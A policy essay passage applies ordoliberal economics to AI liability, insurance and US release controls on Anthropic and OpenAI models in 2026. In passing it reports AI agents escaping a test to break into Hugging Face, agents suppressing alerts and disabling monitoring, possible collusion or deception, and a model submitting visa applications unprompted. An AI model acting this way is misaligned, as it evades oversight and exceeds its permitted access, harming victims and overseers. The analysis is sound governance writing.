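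The penalties alone would hardly trouble OpenAI. The unfair competition law caps them at 2,500 dollars per violation. OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, and if a court counted each time as one violation, the total would be little more than 200,000 dollars. A court could count many more, for instance one for each customer it thinks OpenAI misled, but the order for OpenAI to change its practices would still matter more. That order would bind OpenAI but not its rivals, so an ordoliberal would see it as a poor substitute for a rule that binds every lab.

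### How liability induces care

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes will compare the cost of a precaution with the damages it expects to avoid. Suppose an accident would cost 10 billion dollars and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. A precaution that halves that chance is worth 10 billion × 0.5 per cent, or 50 million dollars a year, to society. It is worth the same to the company, so the company will adopt it if it costs less than that. Officials don't need to know anything about sandboxes, because liability, as Think Ordo! points out, leaves the choice of method to the company and gives it a reason to look for cheaper ones.

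The calculation goes wrong when the damage is greater than everything the company owns, because a bankrupt company cannot pay the rest. The table shows what the same precaution is worth each year if the company can lose at most 50 billion.

| Size of the accident | Value of the precaution to society | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.05 billion | 0.05 billion |
| 50 billion | 0.25 billion | 0.25 billion |
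| 500 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.25 billion |
| 5,000 billion | 25 billion | 0.25 billion |

With 500 billion at stake, the company will skip the precaution if it costs more than 0.25 billion a year, although society would gain from it at any cost below 2.5 billion. If the precaution costs 1 billion, skipping it loses society 1.5 billion a year. The American economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986.

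The largest labs have more to lose than the company in the example. Microsoft's valuation of its stake in October 2025 implied that OpenAI was worth about 500 billion dollars. But much of a lab's value lies in its reputation and staff, and would disappear after a catastrophe, just when victims would be seeking compensation. Small labs have far less to lose. So does a subsidiary that a large company sets up for its riskiest work, which is one reason Eucken wanted the people who control a company to answer for its debts.

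Banks had the same problem before the financial crisis of 2008. Avenir Suisse notes that many of them had far too little equity and that governments then bailed them out. It concludes that the crisis would probably have been milder if governments had respected the liability principle. A lab that supplies hospitals, banks and ministries might also expect a rescue.

### Proving who did what

Victims must also be able to prove their case. If only one in four succeeds, the precaution against the 10-billion accident is worth 12.5 million a year to the company instead of 50 million. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding successful victims four times the damage, and a company with 50 billion could pay the resulting 40 billion. It could not pay four times the damage from a 50-billion or 500-billion accident, so higher damages make up for poor proof only when accidents are fairly small.

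A California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Plaintiffs still have to show what people at the company knew. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", which is hard to prove when the agents did something nobody had asked for.

The company holds most of the evidence. Think Ordo! gives the example of an agent that orders the wrong components for a business. To decide whether the model or the business was at fault, a court would need to know what instructions the agent received and what powers it had. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a proper investigation of a case like Hugging Face should also examine whether the agents colluded or deceived anyone and whether particular training runs taught them to behave this way. Such an investigation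 could take months and require deep access to the company. Bonta says that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and a coalition of other states have also demanded more openness from the company.

Anselm Küsters, the cep researcher whose theory of harm concerned chatbots, concludes that liability needs compulsory records. He wants developers to record what their agents do, just as financial intermediaries must document their transactions. OpenAI had such records, since METR's investigators could work from them, so a duty to hand records over is as important as a duty to keep them. The agents must also be unable to tamper with the records. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

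### What European law covers

A European victim would have had similar difficulties. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier. Under it, courts could have ordered the developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a developer's breach of duty had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

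The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 remains, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a victim has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the maker was careless. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also removed countries' option to cap a maker's total liability, which some had used.

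This is close to Eucken's principle, but it would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death or injury, for damage to property unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data that they do not use for work at all. A company also isn't liable under the directive for a product it has not yet put on the market, such as an unreleased model. Hugging Face would have had to rely on each country's ordinary law of damages, which would usually require it to prove fault.

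The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, and it requires automatic records only for high-risk systems. Küsters argues that the Hugging Face incident would therefore probably fall outside the Act's reporting duties. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that term refers to planned trials in the Act, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

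One possible objection to his argument is that at least one of the models in the test had been released, and developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents involving models already on the market. However, the Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that the victim stops in time may cause none of these. Data protection law requires a report when intruders reach personal data, but the duty falls mainly on the company they broke into.

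This is the opposite of what learning from accidents requires. An escape that does little damage is the least harmful warning anyone will get, and the lab where it happened is the only party certain to know about it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has much the same weakness, since it treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone.

### An ordoliberal view of the AI Act

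In *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act*, Manuel Wörsdörfer (2023) judged the draft AI Act by ordoliberal standards. He thought that it could serve Eucken's principles but raised seven objections. His main complaint was that providers would assess their own systems before selling them, while public authorities would check only afterwards. Private standards bodies, in which industry has great influence, would write most of the technical detail. He also distrusted the draft's outside inspectors because they charge fees to the companies they inspect.

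Parliament and the member states adopted a revised Act in 2024, which met some of his objections.

| Objection to the draft | The Act of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Providers assess themselves | Mostly unchanged; outside inspection covers only some high-risk systems |
| Private bodies write the standards without democratic control | Mostly unchanged, though a new advisory forum includes civil society |
| People whom a system harms cannot complain or sue | Anyone may complain to an authority, and some people can demand an explanation; there is no right to damages |
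| Workers have too little protection | Employers must tell workers about high-risk systems, and most emotion recognition at work is illegal |
| Seven kinds of oversight body with unclear roles | Still many bodies, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models |
| Too little money and staff | Member states must provide adequate resources |
| Little attention to the environment | Developers must document the energy use of general-purpose models; most other steps are voluntary |

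The Act therefore did least to address his main objection. He wanted an independent body to assess every high-risk system before it reaches the market. In the published article, *The E.U.’s artificial intelligence act*, he also mentions a more radical idea, "unlawfulness by default", under which a provider would have to prove that its system does no harm before selling it.

The largest change was the addition of rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal had hardly considered. The Commission can now evaluate such a model itself. This is a step towards independent control, but neither these rules nor Wörsdörfer's reform would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because they cover what companies sell and this accident resulted from a test.

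### Compulsory insurance and prior approval

If liability fails because companies can't pay, one answer is to make them buy insurance, as most countries require of drivers. Suppose the company in the example must insure the full 500 billion. A fair premium is 5 billion a year when the chance of an accident is 1 per cent, and 2.5 billion once the precaution has halved that chance. The precaution therefore saves the company 2.5 billion a year in premiums, which is what it is worth to society, even though the company has only 50 billion of its own. Insurers also have a reason to inspect companies and can charge careless ones more without any official taking part.

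This works only if the insurer can tell a careful lab from a careless one. Otherwise both pay the same premium and neither gains anything from taking care. Car insurers base premiums on millions of past accidents, but there has been no AI catastrophe to base one on. Nor could any insurer pay out 500 billion. The nearest precedent is nuclear power in the United States, where a 1957 law requires operators to insure each plant and to contribute to a common fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about 16 billion dollars. The law caps the industry's liability at about that amount, which is the kind of privilege Eucken objected to, and victims depend on Congress for anything more.

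The advantage of a common fund over ordinary insurance is that each operator pays for the others' accidents and so has a reason to watch them. But AI labs that inspected one another would learn their rivals' plans, and established members could refuse to cover a newcomer. A public body would therefore have to run the fund and admit any lab that met its published conditions.

Prior approval can deal with harms too large for anyone to pay for. An authority that requires the precaution can demand any version that costs less than 2.5 billion, whatever the company owns. But the authority has to know which precautions work, and the company usually knows better. If two methods reduce the risk equally, one for 1 billion and the other for 0.4 billion, the authority may require the more expensive one because it doesn't know about the other. Companies then have little reason to keep looking for better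 methods. Approval also adds a fixed cost that large labs bear more easily, and it gives whoever grants it power over every developer.

| Remedy | Works best where | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Someone can trace the harm and the company can pay | Too little care against the largest accidents |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers can see how careful a company is | No record of catastrophes, and limited cover |
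| Prior approval | The harm is irreversible or beyond anyone's means | Officials know less than companies and gain power over them |

### When rules must come before the harm

The liability principle is compatible with acting before harm occurs. Eucken also wanted firms to pay for damage they would otherwise push onto others, and he accepted direct limits on what firms may do when prices did not reflect that damage. His examples included the felling of America's forests, which later payment could not restore, and the waste water of chemical works. But he accepted such limits only where the state could identify the damage precisely, because he feared that a vaguer power would let officials direct production.

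Think Ordo! applies similar reasoning to AI. It finds that liability works well where money can compensate for the harm, but is not enough when a system damages critical infrastructure or escapes its operators' control. Oversight must then begin earlier, possibly during development. The case for this is clearest when a loss would be too large for the company to pay, because the company would keep the gains from the risk while the public bore most of the loss. Eucken's liability principle then requires a rule in advance, since a later judgment could not make the company bear the full loss.

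The hardest objection to early rules is that nobody has seen a 500-billion-dollar AI accident, so the figures in the example are guesses and an official could use them to justify almost any rule. Eucken's demand for precision supports this objection where the danger is speculative. The objection is much weaker against rules on how labs run their tests. By OpenAI's own count, its agents have escaped its control more than 80 times, so an authority does not have to guess whether this kind of failure happens, although it is still uncertain how bad the next one could be.

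A legislature could therefore start by regulating how developers test models and leave model approval for later. Every developer above a certain level of capability would have to contain dangerous tests, keep records that its agents cannot alter, report every escape within a few days even if it did no damage, and show that it could pay for a serious accident. Biological laboratories already follow general containment rules, which few people would call economic planning. These duties would also make liability work better, because victims would learn who harmed them and have the records to prove it.

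Sacks is right that courts can discipline a lab. After the break-in, OpenAI published technical reports and, by its own account, strengthened its safeguards before any judge had ruled. But laws against hacking were in force before July, and they did not make OpenAI watch its test closely enough to notice that its agents had left it. For an accident of this size, learning the lesson afterward may have been soon enough. Where one failure could cost hundreds of billions, the ordoliberal case for a rule in advance is stronger than the case for relying on lawsuits, provided that the rule binds every lab and leaves officials little discretion over individual labs.

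## Washington's control over model releases

The ordoliberals relied on the state to restrain private power through rules made in advance, but in June 2026 the US government used its hold over a few labs for its own purposes. It forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models worldwide and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. There was no published standard for what either company had to do to release a model.

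### From the June order to the December deadlines

The government and Anthropic were already in dispute. Anthropic did not want the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to use its models for fully automated killing or mass domestic surveillance. In February the department declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. The announcement led the White House to draft an executive order on such models.

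President Trump planned to sign the order in May with technology executives as guests. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly because of phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The draft would have given the government access to new models for 90 days.

On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models it covers. Developers may let the government examine a covered model before release, and may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. Trump ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

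Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. The requirement also applied inside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes' notice. Because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

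On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On the same day OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

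In the autumn the government turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord's terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

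The accord had no dates until 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has promised to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The companies also choose and pay the auditors, so Karpf's doubts about evaluators whom a lab invites apply here too.

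### Licensing without a licence

The administration says it finished the framework for examining models on 1 August, but it did not publish it. Conner (2026), in the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He points out that the public does not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether a lab that takes part may still share its models with foreign governments.

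Conner makes the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, where he works. He thinks no single step amounted to licensing but the steps together did, because every lab had seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, came to the same conclusion in June. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

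OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence for this reading. The company had planned an open launch but dropped it without an order, and Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news". OpenAI may also have wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer, but a lab in that position is hardly free to refuse. Anthropic did refuse, according to Sacks, when officials asked it to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and it then received the letter.

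The campaign group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often officials have asked for changes to a model since the summer, or whether they treat all labs alike.

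### General, published and predictable rules

None of the government's actions in 2026 fully met Eucken's standard of general rules that firms can know in advance.

| Date | What the government did | Which firms | Were the terms public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Invited labs to share models before release | Any developer that volunteers | Yes, apart from the classified test |
| 12 June | Required a licence for foreign access to two models | Anthropic | Not until Bloomberg obtained the letter |
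| 26 June | Asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Only what OpenAI disclosed |
| 1 August | Finished the framework for reviewing models | Not known | No |
| 29 September | Agreed the accord | Six signatories | Yes |
| 3 December | Set deadlines under the accord | The same six | Yes |

The accord comes closest to an economic constitution, but it does not bind Amazon or Microsoft, which also develop models, and it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An economic constitution in the Freiburg sense is law, and citizens can invoke it against the government as well as companies.

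The June letter is a clear example of process policy. A general rule might have barred any model that gave attackers more than a certain amount of help. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, but the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, the order punished one company without removing the danger.

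Eucken objected that such decisions teach firms to seek favours and avoid offence. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system". Favours can be as useful to officials as threats. Conner imagines a government that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a trusted partner and refuses it to the Democrats. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but no public rule would prevent it.

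Companies can also use such a system against each other. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it but also sells its own models. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, notes that the shutdown came within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, although the government had reviewed the model before its release. Responsible partners should report security flaws, and there is no evidence that Amazon meant to hurt a competitor. Still, a process that lets one company's private report remove another's product within a day will attract reports that are less honest.

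The telephone calls in May fit the same pattern. Technology leaders objected that a longer review would slow American labs in the race with China and could turn into licensing. Washington responded with a weaker general rule, then about three weeks later imposed a much harsher one on Anthropic alone. A 90-day review might have found the flaw before the model's public release.

### Why a few firms are easier to control

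Conner names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the three American labs with a clear lead. If a government wants to keep a certain ability from the public, and each lab that has it independently has a 90 per cent chance of giving in to pressure, the chance that all three give in is about 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With 20 labs, it is 12 per cent. Having fewer labs also means the government needs only a few meetings. In September, the heads of the leading companies sat around one table.

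This is close to the bargain that Crane describes between the Nazi regime and a few large firms. American labs, however, can sue and criticise the president, and their staff can resign, none of which was safe in Germany after 1933. But such a bargain can arise without a dictatorship, since it requires only a government with something to withhold and a few firms with a lot to lose. Officials can also pressure the labs through compute, which the labs rent from a handful of companies.

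Size also helps a firm resist government pressure. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A small lab would have lacked that protection and might have waited months for a settlement. Dispersed power therefore makes it harder for a government to control the whole market, but it does not protect each firm.

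### What European users lost

Everyone lost access to both Anthropic models on 12 June, but Americans began regaining it sooner than Europeans. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American. The first users of GPT-5.6 were also a small set of American companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. For a few days at the end of June, some American companies had access to two of the best models in the world that their European competitors could not use.

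The loss was small, since Anthropic's other models and those of Google and OpenAI kept working, and most users could manage for 18 days. It mattered more that European governments had no part in the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but this gave Britain no say in its withdrawal. The EU can order Meta to open WhatsApp and can fine Google, because both do business in Europe, but it has no similar power over the US Commerce Department. A European company that had built a product on Fable 5 had to find a replacement in one evening. It could not rely on the June executive order, which gives nobody rights that a court would enforce.

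In Böhm's terms, the private power of American labs over European customers had become a tool of American state power. Competition among the labs does not solve this, because the same government has power over all of them. European suppliers would help, as would open-weight models, which no government can switch off. The shutdown strengthens the German expert commission's case for European AI infrastructure. But requiring hospitals, ministries and power companies to be able to switch to a second model from another country would cost far less than the state investment fund the commission proposed, and would give lobbyists less to ask for.

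Officials would quickly object that open-weight models cannot be withdrawn once released. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, keeping it on one company's servers would have been a great advantage, because that made it possible to withdraw the model within hours.

### The case for discretion

A government cannot always wait for a general rule. Sacks said the flaw in Fable 5 made a cyber weapon operable, and that export control was a last resort against a company that would not act. If such a flaw let attackers do 100 million dollars of damage a day, they would do about 18 billion dollars of damage in the six months it might take to make a public rule. In such cases the Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter, which immediately and privately imposes a licence requirement on one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls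 Directive”* notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to China, though never so broadly.

Officials also have reasons for secrecy. Explaining exactly how to get around a model's safeguards would give attackers instructions, and publishing a test of hacking ability would help labs train models that pass it. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos for legitimate reasons. The break-in at Hugging Face a month later showed that the fear of what such models can do had some basis.

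These arguments support an emergency power, but they don't justify the one Washington used. Officials could keep the details of a flaw secret and still publish the standard that a model has to meet. When they need to act quickly, they can act before hearing the other side, but they should hear it soon afterwards. The letter did not explain the security concern, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Commerce did not formally consult other departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that Commerce did not have to. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and the government called it grave. Each had an interest in its own account, and nobody outside could check either one.

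Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials have only blunt tools because there is no trusted, standard process for evaluating models. The administration had discretion partly because it had made no rules. It had spent a year opposing AI regulation, so it had nothing milder to use when it became alarmed.

### Authoritarian liberalism

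Critics of ordoliberalism would not be surprised that a state strong enough to discipline business used its strength arbitrarily. Their argument predates the Freiburg programme of 1936. In September 1932 Alexander Rüstow told a conference of German economists that he wanted a strong state above the economy's interest groups. Two months later the jurist Carl Schmitt, who soon joined the Nazi Party, spoke to Ruhr industrialists about a sound economy in a strong state.

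The constitutional lawyer Hermann Heller, a Social Democrat, replied to Schmitt in a 1933 essay titled "Authoritarian Liberalism?". He argued that Schmitt's state would rule dictatorially over politics and opinion but would not exert its authority over big business. It would also withdraw from social policy. Heller thought such a state would have to be authoritarian because most Germans would not vote for this programme for long.

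Two political theorists have since turned this argument on the ordoliberals themselves. Werner Bonefeld argues in *The Strong State and the Free Economy* (2017) that they wanted a strong state because a free economy has to be created and policed, above all by keeping workers' and voters' demands out of it. Thomas Biebricher, in *The Political Theory of Neoliberalism*, stresses their distrust of parties and organised interests. He sees a similar wish to put economic policy beyond voters' reach in the EU's budget rules after the euro crisis.

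The charge is well supported for the early 1930s. Eucken wrote in 1932 that mass parties had dragged the state into the economy and weakened it, and he said little about how voters should control the stronger state he wanted. The charge fits the later record less well, since Böhm pursued his programme in parliament and accepted the compromise of 1957.

Heller's description of a state that is hard on citizens and soft on capital also fits Washington only in part. The government does go easy on big business when it lets companies police themselves under a voluntary accord. But in June it shut down a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people, and the company it acted against was one of the most valuable in the country. In 2026, whether the government was hard or soft seemed to depend on which company it was dealing with.

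### Who binds the state

Ordoliberals answer these critics that the state must obey rules too. In Böhm's private law society, a constitution binds the state. Eucken measured a state's strength by its ability to refuse privileges, and by that measure Washington was weak in 2026. It rewrote an order after some phone calls and dealt with companies one at a time. Its power over Anthropic was a sign of the same weakness, because a government without rules has none to cite when a company asks for special treatment.

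This diagnosis is convincing, but it doesn't explain how to fix the problem. An official who benefits from discretion will not give it up because Eucken explained its dangers. The Freiburg writers could leave aside the question of how to constrain officials partly because others solved it. The Allies had removed the dictatorship, and West Germany adopted a new constitution in 1949 and, in 1951, gained a constitutional court that could strike down laws. Ordoliberalism explains what a state bound by rules should do, but it has to draw on constitutional law to explain how to bind the state.

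Eucken's own remedy for private power was an independent office. The United States has one in the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress designed to stand apart from the president. Yet Trump chose its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to lead the new AI task force with the director of national intelligence, and Sacks and several cabinet members also belong to it (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). Within days the task force was telling labs to report and fix any rogue behaviour by their models at once, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The demand is sensible, but the task force answers to the president, and Ferguson now advises him on companies that the competition authority he heads may have to prosecute.

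An independent safety office might still have suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, since it would have had the same alarming report. But it would have been more likely to test GPT-5.5 for the same flaw and to treat both companies alike. Biebricher objects to such offices because voters cannot easily remove their staff. Congress can reduce this problem by setting the office's standards itself and keeping the right to overrule it.

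Courts had good grounds to intervene. Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to nearly every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that users who query a model never see its weights or code, and that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The article calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

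The courts had little time to use these grounds. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Congress had also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law under which judges review agency decisions. A lab also has strong reasons to negotiate rather than sue. Suppose its model earns $10 million a day. If the lab gives way and the order ends after 18 days, it loses $180 million. If it sues and wins after 200 days with the model switched off, it loses $2 billion. This calculation changes only if a judge suspends the order at the start.

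A better statute could keep the emergency power but limit it. When a federal judge restrains someone without hearing them first, the order normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. If the same limit had applied to Commerce, the department would have had to justify its letter to a judge by 26 June, in a closed hearing if necessary. Conner wants Congress to add compulsory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional veto to any power to restrict a model, and Anthropic asked in June for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An ordoliberal could support all of this if the same standard applied to every lab above a given level of capability.

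None of it would have helped with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI complied with a request. A judge cannot suspend a request, and a company that wants more favours will not complain about one. Congress could require officials to publish any request to delay or limit a release within a few days of making it. Competitors, customers and foreign governments would then at least know about the request and could demand a reason.
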